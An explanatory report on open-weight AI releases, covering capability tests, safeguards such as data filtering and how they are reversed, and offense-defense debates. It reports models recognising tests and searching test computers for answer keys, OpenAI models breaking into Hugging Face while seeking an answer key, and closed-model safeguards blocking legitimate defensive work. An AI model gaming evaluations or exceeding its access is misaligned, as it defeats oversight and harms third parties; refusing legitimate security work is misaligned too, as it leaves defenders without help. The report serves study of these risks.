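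One success in ten attempts is too little data to estimate how often Kimi K3 would succeed. If the true rate were 10%, an attacker who tried ten similar networks would have about a 65% chance of breaking into at least one. Real networks would usually be harder to break into, because the simulated one had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path that its builders had deliberately left open. But an attacker could spend months improving the model for this kind of work, whereas the agencies had only a preliminary look at it.

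### From test scores to real harm

In biology the gap between a test and real harm is wider, because someone has to do the physical work. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Researchers have run randomised trials to find out whether such a model would help a beginner in a laboratory. They assign novices at random to a group with AI or a group with only the internet, and measure the uplift, which is the difference between the groups in how many people complete the same task.

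In a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025). Two extra successes could easily be luck, and staff helped participants who got stuck. An eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic found no evidence that AI helped participants, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

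*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to attempt five tasks that together resemble the laboratory work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. One group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which the companies supplied without their usual safety filters. Participants received no laboratory training beyond safety rules.

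| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Grew cells successfully, one of the core tasks | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

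The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because only nine people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect on novices using the models available that summer.

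Results were very different for tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better still when working alone, so the novices were not getting the best performance out of them.

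The laboratory trial suggests several reasons why good answers did not turn into completed experiments. Models often proposed the wrong DNA sequences or chemicals, and beginners could not tell. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading. About 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture, although a picture might have helped a model spot what was wrong.

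These obstacles would matter less to a trained biologist. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university-level training may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anyone deciding whether to release a model has to consider such people too, and a trial of beginners can't show how much the model would help them. Real attackers would also face obstacles that the trial's participants did not, such as finding a laboratory and obtaining the materials.

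Forecasters expected the laboratory trial to find more uplift than it did. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak only to double.

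A developer therefore should not treat a high score on a biology test as proof that its model would cause an outbreak, or use the 2025 trial to conclude that a 2026 model is safe. Open-weight models have followed closed ones so quickly that the best of them may now be at least as good at biology as the models in that trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

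### How worst-case tests mislead

A worst-case test is better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Completing a harmful task shows that a modified model has the ability, but failure may only mean that the testers missed something an attacker would find.

Testers may put in too little effort. A real attacker can spend months on a single goal, while a testing team often has weeks to cover several subjects. Small details can also change a score. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's results on mathematics tests fell by 5–10% without a prompt that Z.ai had recommended. Reflection AI noticed that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the scoring software miss clear answers. It corrected the error for every model, but a less careful team might have underestimated how much biology some of them knew.

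Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model will look safer than it is if it does worse on purpose, and more capable than it is if it finds the answers. In one of Reflection AI's biology tests, Beam and another open-weight model, Inkling 1T, searched the test computer for information about how the test worked, and Beam looked for files that might contain the expected answers. Neither found anything useful, so their scores on that test still reflect their ability. Testers can catch this behaviour by reading records of what a model did, as Reflection AI did here. They can also block obvious shortcuts, as Wallace and colleagues did with websites that contained solutions to their hacking puzzles.

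A test can also miss an ability if the model lacks the right tools. The web browser and the removal of refusals accounted for most of the modified gpt-oss's improvement in biology, so a test without a browser would have missed much of it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that software built around a model can make it more capable and can sometimes get it to give help it would otherwise refuse. Testers should therefore try the best tools an attacker could get, including ones the developer does not plan to publish.

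Even a thorough test can go out of date, because people develop better training methods and tools for the same weights, and cheaper computing makes more attempts affordable. The 367 attempts that gpt-oss needed on hard puzzles become less of an obstacle as running the model gets cheaper. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer makes a major change to a model's training, tools or form of release. If the weights are already public, a new test can only warn defenders and inform the next decision. A developer whose model comes close to a dangerous threshold should therefore assume that someone will eventually get it past that threshold.

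## Building safeguards that survive release

If testing shows that an attacker could make a model dangerous, the developer can keep the weights closed, or try to make the model safer and test it again. Many of the safeguards on closed models run on the developer's computers, so an open release has to rely on safeguards inside the weights.

### Safeguards around the model and inside it

| Safeguard | How it works | After the weights are public |
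|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer looks for signs of abuse in users' requests | Gone |
| Account bans | The developer cuts off people who misuse the model | Gone |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs block dangerous requests and answers | Users can switch them off |
| Labels on AI-made content | The service adds a hidden mark to text, images or video | Users can leave out or strip the mark |
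| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | Stays in the weights, but is easy to remove |
| Unlearning | The developer trains a finished model to suppress dangerous knowledge | Stays in the weights, but the knowledge often comes back |
| Data filtering | The developer removes dangerous material before training | Stays in the weights, and takes more work to reverse |

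A developer can still publish its filters alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues consider this valuable even though users can trivially disable them. For example, ready-made filters make it easier for a school to block dangerous answers in a homework helper it builds on an open model. This protects the school's pupils but does not stop an attacker.

Anyone who has the weights can easily undo refusal training, so Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* does not count refusals as a durable safeguard. Before publishing its Inkling models, the company made versions that complied with harmful requests and based its release decision partly on what those versions could do. Refusals still prevent some careless or impulsive misuse, because most people use a model without modifying it.

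Unlearning has two weaknesses. First, it tends to damage legitimate abilities. Dangerous and harmless science share vocabulary and lines of reasoning, so changing the weights to suppress the dangerous material also affects the harmless material, a problem that *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) calls "concept bleeding". Second, the suppressed knowledge tends to return after a little further training, which suggests that much of it was still in the weights. Data filtering avoids the second weakness by keeping the knowledge out of the model from the start.

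### How data filtering works

A language model picks up most of its factual knowledge during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. If the developer removes documents about a dangerous subject beforehand, an attacker has to teach the model that subject instead of uncovering knowledge it already has. Teaching it takes suitable documents, computing power and some skill.

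The most thorough public test of this idea in language models comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a project of EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They built a filter for biology that could help someone create a biological threat. It had two stages:

1. A program searched every training document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject. About 92% of the documents passed at this stage.
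2. A small AI classifier read the remaining documents and decided which ones were really about the dangerous subject. A virus can turn up in a history book or a news story, so keywords alone catch a lot of harmless text.

Because the first stage needed only simple text searches, the whole process used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed the 8.4% of pretraining documents that the keyword search had flagged.

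They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some were trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Comparing them shows what filtering did, a comparison that isn't possible when a company trains only a filtered model.

The standard test of the missing knowledge uses multiple-choice questions with four options. Random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

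Next, the researchers attacked their own models by training them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. They also still lacked the dangerous knowledge after further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The same harmless training quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's processing of a dangerous subject.

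The researchers detected no loss from filtering in abilities unrelated to biology, such as general knowledge and common-sense reasoning. But Casper and colleagues note that the filters also removed many harmless documents. Any loss of usefulness would mainly affect biologists in neighbouring fields.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the relevant abstract before the question, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one, because they could still understand facts that filtering had removed from their training data. Circuit breaking helped with this problem, so filtering and circuit breaking work better together. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

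O'Brien and colleagues argue that this weakness may not matter much for information that is easy to find, since an attacker could read it without the model. Their argument is reasonable for a single paper but weaker for a model that can search hundreds of papers, combine them and correct a beginner's misunderstandings.

### The price of reversing it

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a full attack of this kind on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which takes ten thousand training steps, costs about $50 in rented computing time. The attack used around 300 million tokens, less than 1/1,800 of the 550 billion used in the original training.

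Retraining a model a hundred times larger on the same amount of text takes roughly a hundred times as much computing power, which would raise the cost to about $5,000. The larger model might also need more text. Maiwald and colleagues found this in models of proteins, but an earlier study of small language models found the opposite. Either way, the cost would be small for the attacker OpenAI imagined when it tested gpt-oss, who had at least a million dollars' worth of computing time.

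The estimate leaves out the work of collecting the documents, which may be harder than paying for the computers, and assumes the attacker knows how to train a model. These obstacles would stop many people, but only until someone shares a restored copy, as people already do with models that never refuse.

### Evo 2

Evo 2 is an AI model trained to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence. Its training data contained about nine trillion letters of genetic code from all the main branches of life. The model can estimate how a mutation will affect an organism, which is useful in medicine and basic research. Similar predictions about viruses could help someone make them more dangerous, so the developers excluded from the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi.

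The exclusion made Evo 2 worse at handling human viruses, as *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how well this held. They further trained a seven-billion-parameter version on some of the excluded viruses, then tested it on others they had left out of that training.

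The result depended on how closely the viruses were related. When the model had trained on other species in the same genus, it could handle the held-back species after less than an hour on one high-end chip. When the researchers held back a whole genus, the model improved only partly in one experiment and hardly at all in the other, despite much longer training. Wei and colleagues also found that Evo 2's internal calculations already contained useful information about how mutations affect human viruses, so the model had some of the ability without retraining.

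They could not say how good Evo 2 would have been without the exclusion, because nobody had trained that version. Maiwald and colleagues filled this gap for a similar kind of model. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some with viral proteins and some without. On predicting the effects of mutations, they compared how much the models improved between the smallest size and the largest:

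| Type of protein | Improvement in the filtered models, as a share of the improvement in the unfiltered ones |
|---|---|
| Viral | 36% |
| Non-viral | 99% |

Filtering therefore worked as its designers intended, and worked better in larger models. But the effect was very uneven across virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the loss, while the exclusion made almost no difference for some other families. Restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80, even for the largest model.

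Evo 2's exclusion most hurts researchers who study human viruses to make vaccines and treatments, and those who work on diseases of livestock and crops. Many of them can restore what they need by training the model on public sequences from the viruses they study. A well-equipped attacker can do the same, so the exclusion only modestly hinders either group. It is most effective against people who can't train a model, including some honest scientists.

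### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried a related approach to limit hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. During development, the company noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training text and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. Moonshot removed both before releasing the model openly but kept ordinary programming tasks.

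Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which a model has three attempts to build a working attack on a recently disclosed flaw in real software. A version trained on the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version succeeded on 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

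The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker with the weights can still use the model to exploit four out of five of these flaws. The 9.5-point drop in the success rate may shrink if an attacker trains the model further, because the test covered only the model as Moonshot released it.

Two things probably limited the effect. Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The removal also came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so the weights already contained anything Kimi K3 had learned about security in its original training.

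Moonshot said it aimed to avoid advancing the frontier of hacking ability with open weights, but it did not promise to make the model harmless. It said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier objected that outsiders could not check this comparison. The British AISI later found that the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which was about five months older. That result is consistent with Moonshot's claim, although AISI used simulated networks rather than Moonshot's test.

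A model that fails more often at producing working attacks is less useful to security teams, who often need one to prove that a flaw is serious enough to repair. Ordinary programmers seem to lose little. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a difficult programming test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. There may still be some loss, since we don't know how the version with the security material would have scored.

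Even with these limits, Moonshot's comparison is more informative than a company's statement that it has "filtered dangerous data". It gives scores with and without the material, so readers can see that the difference is small. Maier suggests that other developers could be asked for the same two scores.

### Modular training

Filtering gives everyone the same reduced model. A company that wants to sell a full version to vaccine makers and publish a safer one has to train two models, which is very expensive near the frontier. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic and the technology company AE Studio, proposes a way to produce both versions from one training run.

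Their method, called GRAM, adds small modules to the layers of the model, with one set for each sensitive subject. Most training text changes only the shared part of the model, except when a module is occasionally switched on for practice. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared part learns from it only some of the time, so knowledge of virology collects mainly in the module. The developer can remove that module before publishing the weights and keep it for approved users.

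Roland and colleagues tested the method on 800-million-parameter models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Keeping or deleting each of the four modules gives 16 possible versions of one model. Deleting a module weakened the model in that subject about as much as filtering would have, and the model performed nearly as well as an ordinary one on everything else. Filtering needed five times as much training to produce the five versions they compared.

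GRAM's most practical advantage appeared when the labels were incomplete. Real filters miss documents, so the researchers labelled only half of the training data. They measured how much knowledge of each deleted subject remained by the share of its training an ordinary model would need to do equally well. That share was 60% with GRAM and 85% with filtering. The researchers think that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled documents on that subject.

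Much of the 60% reflects general language skill, which helps a model predict any text, including papers on a subject that the developer has deleted, such as virology. The share fell for both GRAM and filtering as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, probably because a larger model gains more from specialised knowledge that it can't pick up elsewhere.

GRAM does not yet justify a release. To test whether deleted knowledge would return, Roland and colleagues retrained the models on only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect a more determined attacker to recover some of that knowledge. They measured how well the models predicted text but did not test whether the models could help with a harmful task. Nobody knows whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a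 useful assistant. The largest model in the study was hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.

### What a decision-maker can count on now

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo the safeguards of any open model. A safeguard can only make misuse harder, so its value depends on how much harder and for whom. They find the strongest evidence for filtering whole fields of science or engineering out of the training data. Filtering has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as producing abusive text.

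Even in biology, whether filtering works depends on the details. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's gpt-oss as a case in which it was ineffective. We don't yet know whether filtering can separate attack from defence in computer security, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is not an encouraging example.

Filtering may also stop working as models improve. Thinking Machines suggests that it suits biology because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental results that a model can't work out by reasoning. But the company accepts that a sufficiently capable model might work out some of what the developer removed. The studies that found filtering more effective in larger models tested none above 5 billion parameters, so they don't show whether this holds for models with trillions. Developers also have to filter images and text in many languages, and they may discover a mistake only after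 months of training.

A developer has to choose data filtering or modular training before it trains the model, often long before anyone considers publishing the weights. If the model has already learned something dangerous, the developer can add refusals and unlearning, but a skilled attacker can undo both. The developer would have to train a new model, or delay or restrict access to the existing one.

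A funder or regulator who is told that a model has durable safeguards can ask how much data the developer removed, how the model scores with and without the removal, how much money and time skilled testers needed to reverse it, and whether they also tried giving the model the missing information directly. Suppose the testers needed $10,000 and a month of a specialist's time. The safeguard would offer some protection against a lone amateur until someone published a restored copy, but almost none against a criminal group that could hire a specialist.

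## Judging whether attackers or defenders gain more

Publishing a model's weights makes most of its abilities available to determined attackers, who can undo the safeguards, and to the hospitals, software companies and security researchers that have to defend against attacks. The offense-defense balance describes which side gains more once a capability is widely available, and it can differ between capabilities of the same model. For example, skill at finding software flaws may help defenders more than attackers, while knowledge of virology may do the opposite.

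### What decides the balance

A general framework for judging the balance comes from Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, who asked whether publishing AI research makes misuse more or less likely. Publication can teach attackers how to misuse a technology, but it can also help defenders protect against that misuse. Five factors decide which effect is larger:

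1. Whether each side would get the knowledge anyway. If attackers already have it, publishing it mainly informs defenders.
2. How well each side can use it. A method that requires a laboratory and years of training is of little use to a lone criminal.
3. How much effort defenders put into finding a solution once they know about the problem.
4. Whether an effective solution exists.
5. How hard it is to get the solution to everyone who needs it.

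Shevlane and Dafoe observed that AI researchers had borrowed many of their arguments from an older debate about whether to publish software flaws. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders. The company responsible can usually write a fix, called a patch, and send it to users over the internet at almost no cost. Attackers might also have found the flaw on their own, in which case secrecy would only have kept users from protecting themselves.

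Defenders do much worse on the last two factors in biology than in software. Some dangerous viruses have no vaccine. Even when a vaccine exists, it can't be sent out like a software patch, because factories have to make it and health services have to give it to millions of people. Research that explains how to make a virus more dangerous may therefore help an attacker long before it leads to any protection. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that AI researchers should not assume that openness favours defence just because it often does in software.

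An assessor applying the framework to an open-weight model has to consider the five factors for each kind of weakness that the model could help someone exploit. A published software flaw is a single problem that somebody can fix, but a model that is good at finding flaws can keep finding new ones for as long as people run it, including in software that its developer has never seen.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

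In July 2026, after reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models, technology companies argued publicly about the balance. On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations published an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla and the security company CrowdStrike. They accepted that open weights carry real risks, but they made three arguments that open weights improve security:

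- Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond.
- When many people can examine a model, they can find its weaknesses and develop better safeguards, much as openness has helped make software secure.
- Attackers can break into closed models too, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. But he denied that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

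His main example was biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, but defending against it would take years. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, as evidence that defence is slow even when it goes well. He wanted developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

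The two sides disagreed less than the public argument suggested. The signatories wrote that open models "broaden defensive capability", which could be true even if attackers gained more. Amodei claimed only that tests should settle whether attackers gain more, not that they always do. Each side relied on the field that suited its case, and the signatories' letter does not mention biology. Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips that run open models, several other signatories publish such models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

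The letter's comparison with open-source software holds only in part. When a volunteer finds a flaw in an open-source program, the maintainers can fix it, and users become safer by installing the new version. A safer version of an open-weight model does not protect people in this way, because attackers can keep using the old one. Outside scrutiny still helps people who want to use the model safely, and it can help developers make the next one safer.

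Amodei's biological example depends partly on how much AI would help an attacker in a laboratory, which is uncertain. The trials with beginners found little effect, but they used models that are now old. His point about defenders is firmer, because vaccines would be slow to make and distribute no matter how the attacker got the virus.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Eight days before the letter, Hugging Face, one of its signatories, had published an example of defence with an open model. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents broke into the company's systems. The agents uploaded a dataset that ran commands on one of the company's servers, then stole credentials and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through security warnings, detected them. The staff then had to work out what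 the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

The company's staff first tried closed models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials listed in the log from leaving the company.

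GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in, but the company's monitoring had already found it. The case shows that a capable model without a provider's restrictions can be very useful in an emergency. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who supports open models, drew a broader conclusion in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, arguing that the case clearly showed why open models make cyber defence easier. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

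The case also provides no evidence about how attackers use open models, because the attack came from closed models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that OpenAI's models broke in by accident during a test, while looking for the test's answer key. It names Claude Opus and Claude Fable as the models Hugging Face could not use for its investigation.

OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that give vetted security teams access to their most capable models for hacking, according to SC Media. If Hugging Face had joined one before the attack, it might have been able to analyse the log with a closed model, but it would still have had to send sensitive data to another company. Hugging Face was not the only defender whose work closed models blocked. A security specialist told SC Media that he still used the older Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate work.

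GLM-5.2 had been public for a month when Hugging Face used it. The case therefore supports defenders having at least one capable open-weight model, but it is weaker evidence that they need every new one. Hugging Face advised other organisations to prepare for an emergency by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves.

Criminals benefit from the same privacy and lack of restrictions. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. A gang could have agents break into a network, then maintain and expand their access with only occasional supervision.

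### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried a different way of helping defenders. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complex attacks on software by itself, but withheld it from general release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). According to INL, an American national laboratory, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to the model so they could look for more flaws.

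*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that defenders using a closed model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Their head start over people using open models lasted less than five months, until Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks. They concluded that it made significantly more hacking ability available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that it could help defenders too.

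Glasswing is good evidence that defenders can find a great many flaws if they get a model first. The number of flaws found is weaker evidence of how much safer users became, because somebody still has to write and test a patch, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* studied patches for the Firefox browser, which is close to the best case because it downloads updates automatically. Even there, half of the patches took 19 days or more to reach a release. Business software typically takes many weeks or months.

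Patches can also help attackers, because they reveal where a flaw was. Silcock (2026), a software developer, describes in *Is this the new cyber normal?* how AI agents can compare the old code with the new, identify the repaired flaw, and build an attack on computers that do not yet have the patch. Silcock thinks defenders should assume that an attack may already be circulating when a security patch is announced. Because the patch narrows the search, an attacker may be able to do this with an open-weight model several months behind the frontier.

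Small organisations benefit from a programme like Glasswing only if they install the resulting patches. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that many have spent little on security because they assumed attackers would not bother with them. AI makes attacks cheaper, so targets that were not worth a skilled criminal's time may become profitable. The paper predicts that many of these organisations will improve their defences only after attackers have done serious damage.

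### The October 2026 vulnerabilities

In October 2026, companies and software projects disclosed a series of severe vulnerabilities, and some people called the month "Black October". The most serious were two flaws in PHP, a programming language used on nearly 70% of websites. An attacker could use them to take control of a web server without a password (Sabin, 2026, *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*). Two security companies found the flaws with closed models. Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz used Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

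The table combines Silcock's account with dates from Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | An outside audit found one of the two flaws. PHP's maintainers left it because they had more urgent problems, could not agree on a fix, and knew of no way to exploit it |
| 17 October 2026 | The first known attempts to exploit the flaws took place |
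| 20 October | After information leaked, the maintainers announced that they would publish patches the next day |
| 21 October | The patches came out, and large numbers of attacks began soon afterwards |

Researchers using OpenAI's model turned a flaw from 2024 into a working attack in two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. Defenders have often delayed fixing flaws nobody knew how to exploit. Delaying is now riskier because AI can work out the complicated steps that used to make an attack impractical.

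Defenders gained an advantage from the discovery but partly lost it. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that, according to OpenAI, frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. Yet the attempts on 17 October mean that at least one attacker knew about a flaw four days before the patches, through either a leak or independent discovery. PHP's maintainers complained that Calif had released a video of the attack and that another company had published fixes six hours early.

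Much of the visible disruption came from precautions. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly to install patches rather than because attackers had broken in (Dowling, 2026, *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*). Silcock reports that some critics also thought the danger was exaggerated, arguing that AI-built attacks often rely on unrealistic assumptions about how a server is set up.

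Flaws in GitLab, a service programmers use to store and manage code, show why it matters who installs a patch. Dowling describes a flaw of the highest severity that had been in the software since 2014. GitLab fixed its own website, but organisations that ran GitLab on their own servers had to update it themselves. eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026) explains that those that had installed the fixes released on 12 October still needed another update. After an attempted attack, the Alpine Linux project discovered that upgrading GitLab had not removed a flaw in its copy of Ruby, the language GitLab runs on, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026).

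Organisations have very little time for such work. When GitLab disclosed another serious flaw in September, attackers began exploiting it the next day (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*).

### What open models can be blamed for

In a post on 6 October, just before the worst of the disclosures, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that there was little public evidence of serious attacks even though GLM-5.3's weights had been available for more than a month. Blanco (2026) likewise reported in *GLM-5.3* that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by then. Lambert also suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought the release would have accelerated an existing trend rather than caused a sudden jump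 in risk.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited his earlier post. He still largely agreed with it but was nervous about it, and noted that he was not a security expert. He conceded that "fine" poorly described an expensive and turbulent period for the software industry, and that some safety researchers had described the coming instability reasonably. He still thought that some warnings had been exaggerated, such as a podcast host's prediction of "an actual disaster" if criminals obtained Mythos.

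Lambert also stressed that a vulnerability does not cause harm by itself. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it. A criminal with the same website would still have to get people to visit it. The experiment is strong evidence that an open-weight model can help build a serious attack, but it does not measure how many people such an attack would harm.

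The October wave does not show that open models shifted the advantage to attackers. Security companies found the PHP flaws with closed models. Somebody may have used an open model to turn a leak or a patch into an attack, which would be consistent with what GLM-5.3 can do, but public accounts do not establish which models, if any, the attackers used.

The lack of attacks traced to open models is weak evidence that they are harmless. OpenAI can search its records for signs that a customer used its models in an attack, but no company has records of what people do with copies they run themselves. Hugging Face could not tell from its detailed log of a break-in which model was responsible. Attackers also need time to build new tools, and a victim may not discover or disclose an attack for months.

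Lambert's claim about an April release is even harder to test. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, the defenders in Project Glasswing had had months to look for flaws and begin repairing them. If Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, attackers would have had the model before the people who could fix many of those flaws knew about them. The fairly quiet September is therefore better evidence about releasing such a model after defenders have had a head start than about releasing it without one.

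### Four questions about a capability

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence in cybersecurity. A developer can make the problem more manageable by asking four questions about each dangerous capability. The answers below are rough judgements for four examples.

| What the model can help someone do | Can defenders fix the weakness? | How fast? | Who has to act? | Would access to the model help defenders? |
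|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a browser that updates itself | Yes | Days or weeks | Mainly the browser's developer | Yes, they can find and repair flaws first |
| Attack software on companies' own servers | Yes | Weeks or months | The software's developer, then every company | Yes, but many companies lack the staff to use it |
| Attack old software that nobody maintains | Often only by replacing it | Possibly years | The owner | Only a little, because somebody must still pay for a replacement |
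| Make a virus more dangerous | Sometimes, with a vaccine or treatment | Usually years | Scientists, manufacturers, health services and the public | It may speed up research, but not most of the other steps |

Repair speed matters most when a developer compares it with the capability lag. Suppose 1,000 companies use a program with a serious flaw, a patch is available today, and in five months attackers will get an open-weight model that can exploit the flaw. If half of the companies still exposed install the patch each month, about 31 will be vulnerable when the model arrives. If only a tenth do so each month, about 590 will be vulnerable, so the same five-month head start protects far fewer companies.

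The owners who have to fix a problem may not know about it or may have little reason to act. Others can occasionally step in. During Operation Endgame, Dutch police removed malware from 14,971 websites that criminals were using to infect visitors, according to Lawfare. But some of the criminal services it disrupted later returned, so a developer should not assume that the authorities will make up for owners' slow repairs.

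Defenders should count as having access to a model only if they can use it for defensive work, including examining real attack code. A large bank may already have approved access to a better closed model and gain little from open weights. A hospital might need open weights because its records cannot leave the building, but it would also need suitable computers and someone who knows how to investigate an attack. Before a release, developers can ask such organisations whether they need the weights and could use them, instead of assuming that everyone who can download them can use them for defence.

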